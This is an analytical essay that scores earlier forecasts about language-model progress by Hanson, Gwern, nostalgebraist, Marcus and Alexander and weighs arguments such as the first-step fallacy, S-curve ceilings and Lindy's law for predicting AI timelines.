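In June 2015 a user of the forum LessWrong linked to Karpathy's post on recurrent networks and wrote that the latest success "implies that strong AI may be near". Strong AI here means a machine with general, human-level intelligence. In the thread, *[Link]: The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, the user offered no argument beyond a quotation from Karpathy. Critics of AI call this kind of inference, from an impressive first result to the final goal, the first-step fallacy.

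Most commenters were unconvinced. One noted that Karpathy himself had called human-level intelligence "really, really far away" in 2012. Another replied that experts can underestimate progress as easily as they overestimate it. A third wrote that the result was just one person playing with well-known techniques and no step towards AI.

The most useful exchange was about the generated Linux code. One commenter thought it only looked like code and was not much better than the output of an n-gram Markov chain. Another replied that the generated code's syntax was considerably better, since the network indented correctly and closed its brackets and quotation marks, but agreed that the network understood the code no better than a Markov chain would. Karpathy and colleagues' later measurements of closing braces support the claim about syntax.

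Someone else questioned whether the samples could settle anything, because the network's only training data was a long stream of C code, which didn't show what happened when a program ran. A person who knew nothing about programming, the commenter argued, might not learn much more from the same material. The commenter suggested asking networks to write programs that met a given specification, instead of debating how realistic their "hallucinations" looked. Another user replied that people's code rarely works the first time either, and that a network could improve its program step by step.

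The original claim can't be scored, because "near" has no date and people still disagree about what would count as strong AI. Its opponents were right about what the 2015 network could do, but too quick to deny that it was a step towards anything more. Predicting the next token of ordinary text and code later became the first stage in training much more capable systems. The best forecasts in the thread were the two modest suggestions about testing. By 2026, developers trained models on programs that had to pass tests, and coding agents ran the programs they wrote and corrected them. Neither commenter predicted when this would happen or how far it would go.

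### Hanson's babblers, 2017

The economist Robin Hanson gave a more general reason to expect little from such systems. In *Better Babblers*, a 2017 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he described writing as knowledge of how words correlate. Simple counts work well for low-order correlations, which relate a word to the one or two before it. Machine learning could also capture somewhat higher orders with enough data, which Hanson had heard meant roughly ten million examples per category.

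He thought this would be enough for games with exact rules, physical tasks that a computer can simulate exactly, and some kinds of translation. In many other fields, people also rely on "deep" structures of concepts that don't reduce well to low-order correlations. His evidence came from 18 years of marking student essays. The median student learned which words go together but usually failed any exam question where the concepts led to a different answer than the usual associations did.

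Hanson used the term "babbling" for speech that relies mostly on low-order correlations, in which he included much polite conversation and many inspirational talks. He predicted that machines would slowly get better at babbling and would imitate weak student essays, so schools would have to work harder to stop students from using them. He also expected people to try to set themselves apart from machines through deeper content, more distinctive personal styles or more ironic and insider talk.

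Hanson's prediction about essays was correct, and he made it five years before ChatGPT appeared. His predictions about styles of speech are too vague to judge right or wrong. His larger implication, that progress in statistical learning would mainly produce better babble, has proved wrong for the systems of 2026.

The matrix multiplication result resembles Hanson's exam question. Aaronson had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that the exponent was 2, so a machine that only repeated common associations would have answered 2. OpenAI's model proved that it is 9/4. The proofs also contain what Hanson would presumably call deep structure. *Understanding the VP ≠ VNP Proof* (Lowengrub, 2026) reduces the VP ≠ VNP proof to a theorem that relates the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute a polynomial to a simple property of a graph. Proving the theorem requires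 new techniques that connect tensors (tables of numbers with several dimensions) to Euclidean geometry. The same techniques gave the lower bound for matrix multiplication.

Hanson's distinction may still be sound. He argued that low-order correlations were not enough for deep knowledge, but never that a machine could not acquire it. If he meant the post as a forecast of the whole field, his mistake was to expect that methods that started with such correlations would stay close to them.

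### Gwern on GPT-3, 2020

Gwern wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Gwern had expected the gains from scale to start running out at about 100 billion parameters, but they did not. GPT-3 could also learn tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to.

From this, Gwern argued for a "strong scaling hypothesis". It holds that once researchers have a design that scales well, larger networks trained on more varied data will develop more sophisticated behaviour, because that is the easiest way to do well on so many different problems. For text, the argument depends on what a model still has to learn as its loss falls. Gwern's rough figures are as follows.

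| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| about 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling and punctuation |
| under 3 | Which words tend to occur together |
| about 2 | How to write sentences that begin to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | How to sound human for a few sentences |
| about 0.7 | Everything a human predictor uses |

According to Gwern, Markov chains and n-gram models begin to fall behind at a loss of about 2 bits per character. Below that, each new skill lowers the loss very little. For example, a model that guesses randomly between "he" and "she" in "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream" loses one bit over 73 characters, or about 0.014 bits per character. Keeping track of who is alive in a story lowers the average loss by far less than that. Gwern concluded that the last reductions in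 loss matter most, because a model can only achieve them through something like understanding.

Gwern also gave several reasons to doubt the argument. It felt like a magic trick, since many algorithms can solve any problem in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe. Learning logic from text might take more text than exists. Models might use up their capacity memorising facts, or their design might prevent them from representing abstractions at all. Gwern thought GPT-3's results made these problems less likely, but nobody had predicted how much scale its new abilities would require.

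Gwern's extrapolation of the loss mistakenly mixes units. It compares a loss of about 3.3 bits for GPT-2 with 1.73 nats for GPT-3, which makes the loss appear to have halved. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the loss fell by only about a quarter. The extrapolation also projects a loss of 1.24 nats for a model with 1,000 times as much training compute as GPT-3. That loss may have been impossible to reach, because the formula leaves out the irreducible loss, which later studies put well above 1.24 nats on other web text.

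The forecast of abilities was much more accurate than the forecast of loss. Gwern asked whether GPT-3 would lead to models 100 times as large, trained on text, images and video, and built into agents that learn by reinforcement on thousands of tasks such as coding. In October 2025, Gwern added a note answering "Roughly, yes". The results of 2026 support that answer, but they don't confirm the strong hypothesis in its pure form, since reinforcement learning and tools contributed so much. Gwern had, however, expected large text models to become one part of such systems.

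Gwern correctly predicted how the technical trend would continue but misjudged how companies would respond to it. In the essay, Gwern called an "arms race" unlikely and argued that Google and DeepMind lacked the conviction to compete with OpenAI until it was too late. Google released PaLM within two years.

### nostalgebraist's four steps, 2021

In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the blogger nostalgebraist agreed with much of this argument but drew the opposite conclusion. The essay was based on nostalgebraist's unusual experience running a Tumblr bot, which had used four successively larger models, from 774 million to 6.1 billion parameters, and had written more than 80,000 posts. nostalgebraist wrote the essay in July 2021 and published it unfinished that November.

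It reconstructs the optimists' argument in four steps:

1. Loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data. This requires no new ideas except perhaps in hardware, so somebody will do it.
2. The loss could keep falling until only the irreducible part is left. Models might instead get stuck earlier, on patterns that are too hard for them, but there was little evidence either way.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in its training text would have a large share of all human abilities. It would have to be able to write a textbook on an advanced branch of mathematics, for example, or play every part in a debate between leading economists.
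4. Loss falls fast enough to make models noticeably more intelligent with each affordable increase in scale.

nostalgebraist accepted the first three steps and rejected the fourth. Even if enough compute would eventually produce general intelligence, the next meaningful improvement might take ten times as much compute or 10^100 times as much. The important abilities might all lie in the last tiny sliver of loss above the irreducible part. Gwern had used almost the same observation to argue that the last bits are the most valuable. If they are also the most expensive, no one may ever reach them.

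Optimists supported the fourth step mainly by pointing out that GPT-3 was more capable than GPT-2. nostalgebraist thought that prompting was a poor way to measure capability. A larger model is better at guessing which task the user wants, and people easily mistake this for greater skill at the task. When GPT-3 translated French badly without examples, it was often not translating at all, so adding examples mostly made the task clear. On most of the tests in the GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 with a few examples did only about as well as BERT-Large, a transformer about 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. Either GPT-3 had abilities that nobody had measured, or its extra size had added very little.

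There was also a theoretical reason to expect gradual change. The loss penalises a model most for what it predicts worst, so training improves its weakest areas first. A small model soon becomes passable at nearly everything, and a larger one becomes slightly better at all of it. This matched nostalgebraist's impression, from reading tens of thousands of samples, that larger models wrote for longer before producing something absurd, but that the absurdities were just as bad. In one GPT-3 sample, the headmaster in a Harry Potter plot dies and turns up alive in a hospital, and then the text turns into a banal film review.

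nostalgebraist predicted that future models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate the routine language tasks that people could already imagine giving to GPT-3. They would not be intelligent in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. Their abstract reasoning would improve but remain weak compared with their other abilities, and little would come of it.

By November 2021 nostalgebraist no longer fully endorsed the essay and had added several corrections. The draft had claimed that nobody knew how GPT models would do with a fairer test, but a paper from March 2021 had already described such a test, and GPT models matched BERT models of similar size on it. The draft had also named arithmetic as the only known case of a sudden jump in performance. Early results from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests, included two tasks on which performance improved smoothly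 and two on which it jumped at about 100 billion parameters. The average over all tasks also began to rise faster at about that size, though nostalgebraist warned that this depended on which tasks the collection contained.

The essay's clearest forecast, about abstract reasoning, was wrong about the systems that followed. It could still be right in a narrower sense, that larger models trained only to predict text would have remained banal. The trends in loss and the known differences between GPT-2 and GPT-3 don't rule this out.

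The observation behind the forecast was better than the conclusion. Once a model's failures are further apart than the length of a proof, it can finish the proof, and a checker can catch many of the absurdities that remain. To someone reading samples, the falling error rate just looks like the same failures at longer intervals. Reading the bot's posts gave nostalgebraist little warning of these gains, because nobody was checking the posts or asking the bot to complete a long task.

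### Marcus and Alexander, 2020 to 2022

In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay listing simple prompts that GPT-2 completed badly. The model, for example, added one trophy to two and got five, and wrote that a person who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English. *My Bet* (Alexander 2022) quotes the essay at length. Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of whether a system without built-in knowledge could learn to understand language from data alone. He thought it had failed despite receiving enormous amounts of data and computing power, and concluded that it was time to invest in different approaches.

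After GPT-3 appeared, Marcus and a co-author made a new list. In one example, a person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the passage with "You are now dead."

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried the same prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 in June 2022. It correctly answered five to seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he marked them, and he gave it 4.5 out of six on the prompts that the earlier GPT-3 had failed. He also tried similar prompts of his own in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's examples. Alexander saw a pattern in which critics name tasks that they say need true intelligence, a larger model performs them a year or two later, and the critics find harder tasks.

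Alexander attributed the improvement to size, but his test did not isolate the effect of size. Marcus's reply refers to the newer model as InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with additional training on instructions and human preferences. That training would help with prompts where the model has to guess what the user wants. In one of Alexander's prompts, for example, a person leaves some keys in a pub and goes home, and the model wrote that the keys were now in a purse. When Alexander rephrased this as an explicit question, the model correctly placed them in the bar.

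A reader called Vitor doubted that image generators would soon follow complicated descriptions, and Alexander bet that they would within three years. *Gary Marcus*, an index to Alexander's blog, lists a later post titled "I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months". That verdict was Alexander's own, and a result for image generators is only indirect evidence about language models.

Marcus accepted that newer systems answered more questions correctly but saw no sign that they had gained models of the world. He offered to bet that within a day of getting access to GPT-4 he could find many failures in its physical and causal reasoning. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined the bet because he also expected Marcus to find them. They disagreed about whether such failures showed that the approach had a ceiling.

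Alexander did not think the models' mistakes showed that they lacked some necessary part of intelligence. He guessed that the human brain has the equivalent of 100 trillion parameters, which would make it 100,000 times larger than GPT-2 and 1,000 times larger than GPT-3. He called this guess irresponsible, but the larger model had already reasoned better than the smaller one. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73 per cent against GPT-3's 63, and few people would conclude from her mistakes that she lacked a necessary part of intelligence. Even so, Alexander put the chance that scaling would produce real models of the world at close to 50 per cent.

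He then gave probabilities, which few others in this debate had done. He was 97 per cent confident that before 2030 someone would produce a language model that Marcus would admit was significantly better, and 66 per cent confident of one that made few or no embarrassing mistakes in practical reasoning. Models have improved so much that the first prediction has come true in substance, though as worded it requires Marcus to admit it. The second has three years left, and solving research problems in mathematics doesn't settle it, because a system can do that and still make silly mistakes about everyday life.

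Alexander's other three probabilities were about how artificial general intelligence would arise. He gave a 90 per cent chance that it would descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3, 66 per cent that it would also do without the hand-built symbolic components Marcus favours, and 40 per cent that it would need no further paradigm shift. No one can settle these forecasts until people agree that some system qualifies. To settle the third, they will also have to decide whether reinforcement learning on checkable tasks was a paradigm shift.

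Marcus replied the same month with *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), which opens with "Probably so". In November 2024 the blog New Savanna agreed with Marcus that events had vindicated him on the limits of scaling. Two years later, however, the main claim of his 2020 essay looks wrong for systems built around language models, which got most of their knowledge from text and have solved famous open problems. A defender could reply that Marcus had called for other methods and that developers did need some, including reinforcement learning and symbolic proof checkers. But he had expected other methods to replace the approach behind GPT-2, and developers instead added them to it.

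### How much these scores show

These few forecasts are a poor sample. People still read them because their authors were well known or because the forecasts were strikingly right or wrong in an interesting way. The authors also influenced one another, so their agreement on a point is not independent confirmation. Alexander refers readers to both Gwern and nostalgebraist, and nostalgebraist quotes Gwern at length.

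Gwern's essay shows how easy it is to pick out successful forecasts in hindsight. Gwern names a handful of researchers who foresaw the rise of deep learning, including Hans Moravec, who in 1998 expected affordable computers to match the human brain in the 2020s. But Gwern doesn't count how many people made equally confident predictions that failed.

A 2022 essay on the blog Nintil looked ahead to AI in 2026 and observed that people had done little with GPT-3 in the two years since its release. Its author blamed the models rather than a lack of experimentation, and thought that nobody had yet learned anything new from a language model. One exception was Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 for writing code. Codex turned out to be a better guide to 2026 than the general lack of results, since programming was one of the fields where models improved most.

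Vague terms such as "near", "smart" and "different approaches" also let a forecaster claim success in several possible futures. A fairer test would collect forecasts in advance, with fixed questions, deadlines and probabilities, and score every one, as forecasting tournaments do. Cotra's January 2026 numerical forecast of time horizons meets most of these conditions. It was too low, but one case can't show whether forecasters usually underestimate AI.

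The table separates claims about later systems from claims about scaling prediction alone where the difference matters.

| Forecaster and date | System seen | Claim | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong user, June 2015 | Karpathy's recurrent networks | Strong AI may be near | Too vague to score |
| Hanson, 2017 | Early chatbots and machine learning | Machines will imitate weak student essays | Right |
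| Hanson, 2017 | Early chatbots and machine learning | Better statistics will mainly bring better babble | Wrong for later systems |
| Marcus, January 2020 | GPT-2 | Learning from text alone has failed, so the field needs other approaches | Wrong for later systems, open for prediction alone |
| Gwern, 2020 | GPT-3 | Larger models will keep gaining new abilities | Right for later systems, open for prediction alone |
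| Gwern, 2020 | GPT-3 | An arms race is unlikely | Wrong |
| nostalgebraist, July 2021 | GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Little will come of larger models' abstract reasoning | Wrong for later systems, open for prediction alone |
| Alexander, June 2022 | GPT-3 with post-training | A much better language model before 2030 (97%) | Right in substance |
| Alexander, June 2022 | GPT-3 with post-training | Few or no embarrassing mistakes before 2030 (66%) | Open |

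## Arguments for and against reasoning from early progress

Most forecasters in the debates of 2015 to 2022 inferred what future text generators would do from what existing ones could do. Both optimists and pessimists rely on this kind of inference, and people have argued about it since the early years of machine translation.

### The first-step fallacy

In June 1952 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half their working time on machine translation. By the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers, according to *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960). The first programs had quickly solved many problems, and expert readers could often make sense of their output. Many researchers felt that a working system was close. Bar-Hillel called this an illusion, because the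 programs had solved only the simplest problems and the "few" that remained were much harder.

Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy" for such reasoning, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used it against AI research in general. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Dreyfus's description of the fallacy as the belief that a single continuous path leads from the earliest programs to AI, which would make even a trivial improvement a step towards the goal. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

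Methods that eventually fail can also succeed early, so early success doesn't prove that a method will reach its goal. How much it should raise confidence depends on how often failing methods produce it. Suppose someone gives a method a 20 per cent chance of reaching its goal. They expect early success 90 per cent of the time if the method will reach the goal and 60 per cent of the time if it won't. After seeing early success, they should raise the chance to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.48), or about 27 per cent.

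Mitchell gives two reasons why approaches that later stall often show good early progress. A network can learn statistical shortcuts that raise its test scores without giving it the skill the test is meant to measure. People also misjudge which tasks are hard for machines. Complex mathematics has turned out to be easier for them than walking down a crowded pavement. The proofs of 2026 are therefore weaker evidence of good everyday judgement than the same proofs written by a person would be. But in 2021 Mitchell also listed holding a conversation as especially hard for machines, and chatbots now do it well.

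### Naming the obstacle

Accusing someone of the first-step fallacy is an objection to the claim that early progress guarantees eventual success, but it doesn't show that any particular method will fail. To show that, a critic has to name an obstacle and explain why the method can't overcome it.

The images of the tree and the hill persuade because everyone already knows the obstacle. A monkey 30 metres up a tree has covered less than a ten-millionth of the distance to the Moon, and trees don't grow much taller than 100 metres. Nobody has comparable figures for how far language models have come towards general intelligence or how far they can go.

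Carlini replies that physical laws explain why neither a tower nor a hot-air balloon can reach the Moon, but no known law sets a limit for language models. Critics instead name things they expect models never to do. Carlini lists four: learn from a few examples, do better than their training data, reason beyond a fixed number of steps and produce new knowledge. By March 2025 he thought models could already partly do the first three. For example, models trained on chess games between weak players played better than anyone in those games.

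The last line Carlini could think of was producing new knowledge, and AI systems crossed it with the mathematical results of 2026. He had named resolving P versus NP as a feat that would obviously impress anyone. That problem is still open, but AI systems have proved its algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP.

According to Nirenburg (1995), Bar-Hillel saw meaning as an obstacle, because a machine would have to process it to translate well without human help. His best-known example is "The box was in the pen". A reader knows that a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen, so "pen" must mean a child's playpen. Bar-Hillel thought he could almost prove that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible, "not only in the near future but altogether".

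Bar-Hillel's verdict held up for decades. In 1995, a talk was still titled *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right* (Macklovitch, 1996). Current language models routinely resolve ambiguities like the one about the pen. Bar-Hillel was right about the programs of his time but too confident that no later program could acquire the necessary knowledge. He also warned against letting a program choose the statistically most likely translation, because the result would read smoothly and its mistakes would be hard to notice. Chatbots do have that fault, but statistical learning still overcame much of the obstacle he had identified.

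The MIT researcher Seymour Papert made a general objection to arguments of this kind in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He wrote that Dreyfus could not imagine how a particular algorithm would work and concluded that no algorithm could do the job. According to Papert, Dreyfus claimed that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong, which robots now play.

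None of this rules out obstacles to further progress. Carlini accepts that anyone who promises a machine better than people at everything has to justify it. But he also wonders whether someone who doubts a trend that has held over six orders of magnitude should have to explain why it will fail over the next three.

Critics today point to a more specific possible obstacle. Readers of Astral Codex Ten discussed Steven Byrnes's argument that a system trained to imitate text can't become a continual learner, meaning one that keeps improving from its own experience. Developers normally freeze a model's parameters before releasing it, so it retains nothing from its work except what it writes down. Some readers replied that reinforcement learning already goes beyond imitation, and that AI companies would put more effort into continual learning if their current methods stopped producing improvements.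 Byrnes's claim can be tested. If he is right, a model that spends months in one job with only its notes to rely on should improve much less than a new employee would.

### The pessimist's version

One method's failure is evidence about another only if the same cause affects both. N-gram models stalled for several reasons, and only some of them apply to transformers, so their stalling doesn't by itself show that transformers will stall too.

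| Cause of the slowdown in count models | Does it apply to transformers? |
|---|---|
| A fixed window of a few words | Hardly, since windows can exceed 100,000 tokens |
| No sharing between similar contexts | No |
| A limited supply of text | Yes, for next-token prediction |
| Diminishing returns from more data and compute | Yes, for loss |
| Rising cost of each further improvement | Yes |

The first two causes largely explain why count models levelled off where they did, so that level does not indicate where transformers will stop improving.

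The limited supply of human-written text is still a problem, though Carlini did not expect a shortage within the next few years. Developers can also create training material, for example by having models attempt problems with checkable answers. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander observes that researchers keep finding ways past such shortages, but that nobody knows how long they can continue.

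The strongest argument for pessimism is diminishing returns, since each improvement costs much more than the last. By Carlini's estimates, training GPT-2 in 2019 cost a few tens of thousands of dollars, and the largest training runs five years later cost a few tens of millions. Another thousandfold increase would raise the cost of one run to tens of billions. Spending can't grow at that rate forever, even if the transformer has no flaw.

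We can't predict from the history of count models when progress in large language models will slow, because that depends on budgets, hardware prices and how much people will pay for better models. Pessimists also tend to leave out that neural networks replaced count models. Anyone who treats this history as a precedent should expect both a slowdown and a replacement for the transformer.

### How soon a new paradigm might come

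Alexander considers such a replacement in another May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that language models can't become artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that researchers need a breakthrough as large as the transformer. He estimates how long that breakthrough will take using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

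Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows how the rule can follow from ignorance. Suppose breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate of k per year. The chance of waiting more than T years is then e^(−kT). If nobody knows k, and every value between zero and some maximum K seems equally likely, the average of that chance over all values of k is:

(1 − e^(−KT)) / (KT) ≈ 1/(KT), when KT is large

Someone who has already waited t0 years wants to know the chance of waiting another t. This is the chance of a total wait longer than t0 + t, divided by the chance of a wait longer than t0:

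P(wait > t) = t0 / (t0 + t)

The transformer appeared in 2017, so in 2026 t0 is nine years. The chance of waiting more than another nine years for a comparable breakthrough is 9/18, or one half, so the median wait is nine years. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, which leaves a 25 per cent chance of a breakthrough within three. For a breakthrough as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25 per cent chance of one within about five. He concludes that people who think AGI needs a new paradigm have no good reason to dismiss it as distant.

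The formula also gives a 25 per cent chance that the wait will exceed 27 years, and an infinite average wait. It supports Alexander's claim that the breakthrough could come soon, but someone could also use it to argue for a long delay.

The result depends heavily on the choice of landmark. The next table applies the formula to five landmarks from Alexander's list.

| Landmark | Years since (2026) | Chance of an equal advance within 3 years | Within 10 years |
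|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 5% | 14% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 16% | 38% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 25% | 53% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 43% | 71% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 60% | 83% |

Using the table requires an estimate of how large the missing breakthrough is, which the two sides disagree about. A breakthrough of the right size might also solve the wrong problem. If AGI needs two breakthroughs as large as the transformer, then under the same assumptions, the chance of getting both within three years is 1/4 × 1/4, or about 6 per cent.

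The sample is also tiny, since the calculation for the transformer uses a single interval, which hasn't ended yet. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, the rule would also have given a median wait of nine years, but the next landmark on Alexander's list came 34 years later. The formula gave a 21 per cent chance of a wait at least that long, so the example is consistent with the rule, but it shows that a median of nine years leaves a substantial chance of a much longer wait.

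Ord warns that one derivation of the rule depends on "knowing exactly nothing" else. Without other information, the estimates are too high as often as too low, but they can be very inaccurate. For example, the rule implies that a 90-year-old will live another 90 years and a five-year-old another five. Cook, in *The longer it has taken, the longer it will take*, similarly advises using any other available information.

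In this case people do know more. The number of AI researchers has grown very quickly, and AI systems now help them, which should shorten the wait, but researchers may already have found the easiest ideas, which should lengthen it. Alexander expects the growth to outweigh the increasing difficulty but gives no measurement of either. The 25 per cent is a reasonable starting guess for someone with no view on these questions, and better information could change it a lot.

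Alexander also expects a new paradigm to start where language models stop and to improve at the same rate. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to scale up, but the large data centres now exist. If scaling stalled, he thinks AI companies would spend a few months trying proposals they already have. He assumes that a good proposal already exists, whereas the Lindy calculation is about one that nobody has discovered.

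Some earlier methods of generating text were replaced more slowly. Bengio and colleagues published their neural language model in 2003, but count models remained standard in translation for about another decade. A new design may not suit chips that companies bought for transformers, and companies might overlook it if it does badly in small tests. It is also unclear what the "same rate" means, because the growth rate of METR's time horizons has changed. Alexander's scenario is possible, but a gap of several years would be just as consistent with this history.

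### Methods that survived

A history from Markov chains through recurrent networks to transformers leaves out most of what researchers tried. Mitchell's account includes the perceptron, an early neural network that the US Navy expected in 1958 to lead to a computer that could walk, talk and be conscious. It also includes expert systems, which applied rules written by human specialists, and Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s. Many people saw these as first steps too. Shannon predicted in 1961 that something close to the robots of science fiction would emerge within 10 or 15 years.

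Leaving out the failures makes progress look more reliable than it was. Suppose researchers start with 16 methods, and each has a 50 per cent chance of stalling in any decade, whatever it has achieved before. After four decades, one method will remain on average. That method has never stalled, yet it still has a 50 per cent chance of stalling in the next decade.

A long record is better evidence if some methods are more durable than others. Suppose half the methods have a 90 per cent chance of surviving each decade and the other half have a 50 per cent chance. After four decades, about 91 per cent of the survivors will be the durable kind. Ord calls this process winnowing. To tell which example better describes AI research, someone would need a list of all the methods that once looked promising, drawn up before anyone knew the results.

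The history also depends on which task historians use to trace it. Transformers predict the next token, as count models did, but the two designs have very little in common. If grammar-based programs had succeeded instead, historians would probably have described steady progress through linguistics and treated Shannon's word pairs as a curiosity.

Pessimists can select their examples too. According to Mitchell, the neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s did well on fairly simple examples but could not scale up to complex problems. A list of failed approaches written in 1995 could reasonably have included them, but about 15 years later, huge data sets, faster chips and better training methods made their successors the leading method in AI. Some of the other stalls in the historical record may therefore be temporary.

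### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

An S-curve grows almost exponentially at first and then flattens out. Suppose E is the value that an exponential trend would reach and L is a ceiling. The usual S-curve then has the value:

E / (1 + E/L)

While E is much smaller than L, the denominator is close to 1, so the ceiling has almost no effect. The table compares two S-curves, with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 hours.

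| Exponential trend (hours) | With a ceiling of 100 hours | With a ceiling of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 500 |

When the trend reaches 10 hours, the curves differ by less than one hour, and measurements of such long time horizons are far too uncertain to detect this difference. If the trend doubles every 3.6 months, it goes from 10 to 100 hours in a year, and by then one curve is at half its ceiling.

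Percentage scores can't exceed 100, so they have to flatten even if the models keep improving. Time horizons have no such limit. Nguyen and Fithian also point out that METR calculates the horizons without using the models' release dates, so the exponential growth is a pattern in the data and not an assumption of the method.

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* It matched the existing points much better than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But they minimised errors in hours and minutes, which gives the latest models most of the influence on the fit, whereas METR had fitted the logarithms. Their curve was steepest on 6 June 2025. An S-curve of this type is steepest at half its ceiling, so the fit implied that horizons would level off at a few hours. Claude Opus 4.6,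 released the same month as the paper, reached about 12 hours.

Ge and colleagues had said that they were not making a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They wanted to show that the data could not settle the question, and they were right. They also explained how separate inventions could produce steady growth. In their model, overall ability is the product of several components, such as basic language skills and trained reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. They proved that if the components start growing rapidly one after another, the product can grow roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. A smooth trend may therefore depend on continued breakthroughs, and it can't be used to predict when they will stop.

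Alexander includes this paper in a list of slowdowns that forecasters predicted too early, along with United Nations projections of birth rates and official forecasts of solar power. He chose these forecasts because they were wrong, so they can't show how often predictions of a slowdown fail. His post also describes a plateau that did happen. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

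He mainly advises studying the process behind a trend, and using Lindy's law only when that is impossible. If the current trend in AI began in 2019, the law gives a median of seven more years and a 22 per cent chance (2/9) that the trend ends within two.

### The case for wide error bars

In his March 2025 essay, Carlini gave several reasons for taking both rapid progress and a plateau seriously. One was his own record of predictions. Until about 2021 he had thought language models were toys, and he had been fairly sure that next-token prediction could not produce more than a few coherent paragraphs.

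Carlini used the American space programme to show how a plateau could happen. NASA received 0.1 per cent of the federal budget when it began in 1958. Its share grew tenfold in three years and then fourfold in the next four. It then halved over the following five years and never recovered, though someone extrapolating from the earlier growth could reasonably have expected a base on the Moon. Voters and politicians had stopped paying for such rapid growth, even though space travel had not run into a physical limit. Carlini thought investors might lose patience with language models in the same way.

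To make the optimistic case, he compared AI to computer chips, where each generation helped engineers design the next. Language models had begun to do something similar by training on their own successful solutions. He said he would become more sceptical if no one showed within a year or two how to train new models on the outputs of existing ones. Reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked has since become a standard part of training.

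One of his warning signs proved misleading. OpenAI had just released GPT-4.5, which he judged only slightly better than GPT-4, and he suggested that further scaling might bring similarly small gains. The growth in time horizons since then makes the plateau Carlini described less likely, but it doesn't rule out a later one. He believed that something fundamental would eventually stop exponential growth, although he had no evidence for it and did not know what it would be. (He joined Anthropic the week after publishing the essay.)

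In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord reaches a similar conclusion. He gives an 80 per cent chance that AI will start to transform the world, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress, between three and 100 years from now. His median is 2038. His main reason is that well-informed people disagree widely and many of them give wide ranges themselves.

A range this wide is hard to prove wrong, and people can use it to justify whatever they already believe. Ord objects to using it that way, because planning for only one plausible date means ignoring the others. Carlini asks sceptics to write down in advance a specific task that would change their minds. He also offered to write a paper with anyone who could devise simple tasks that future models would supposedly fail, and gave a 70 per cent chance that models would solve them within a year or two.
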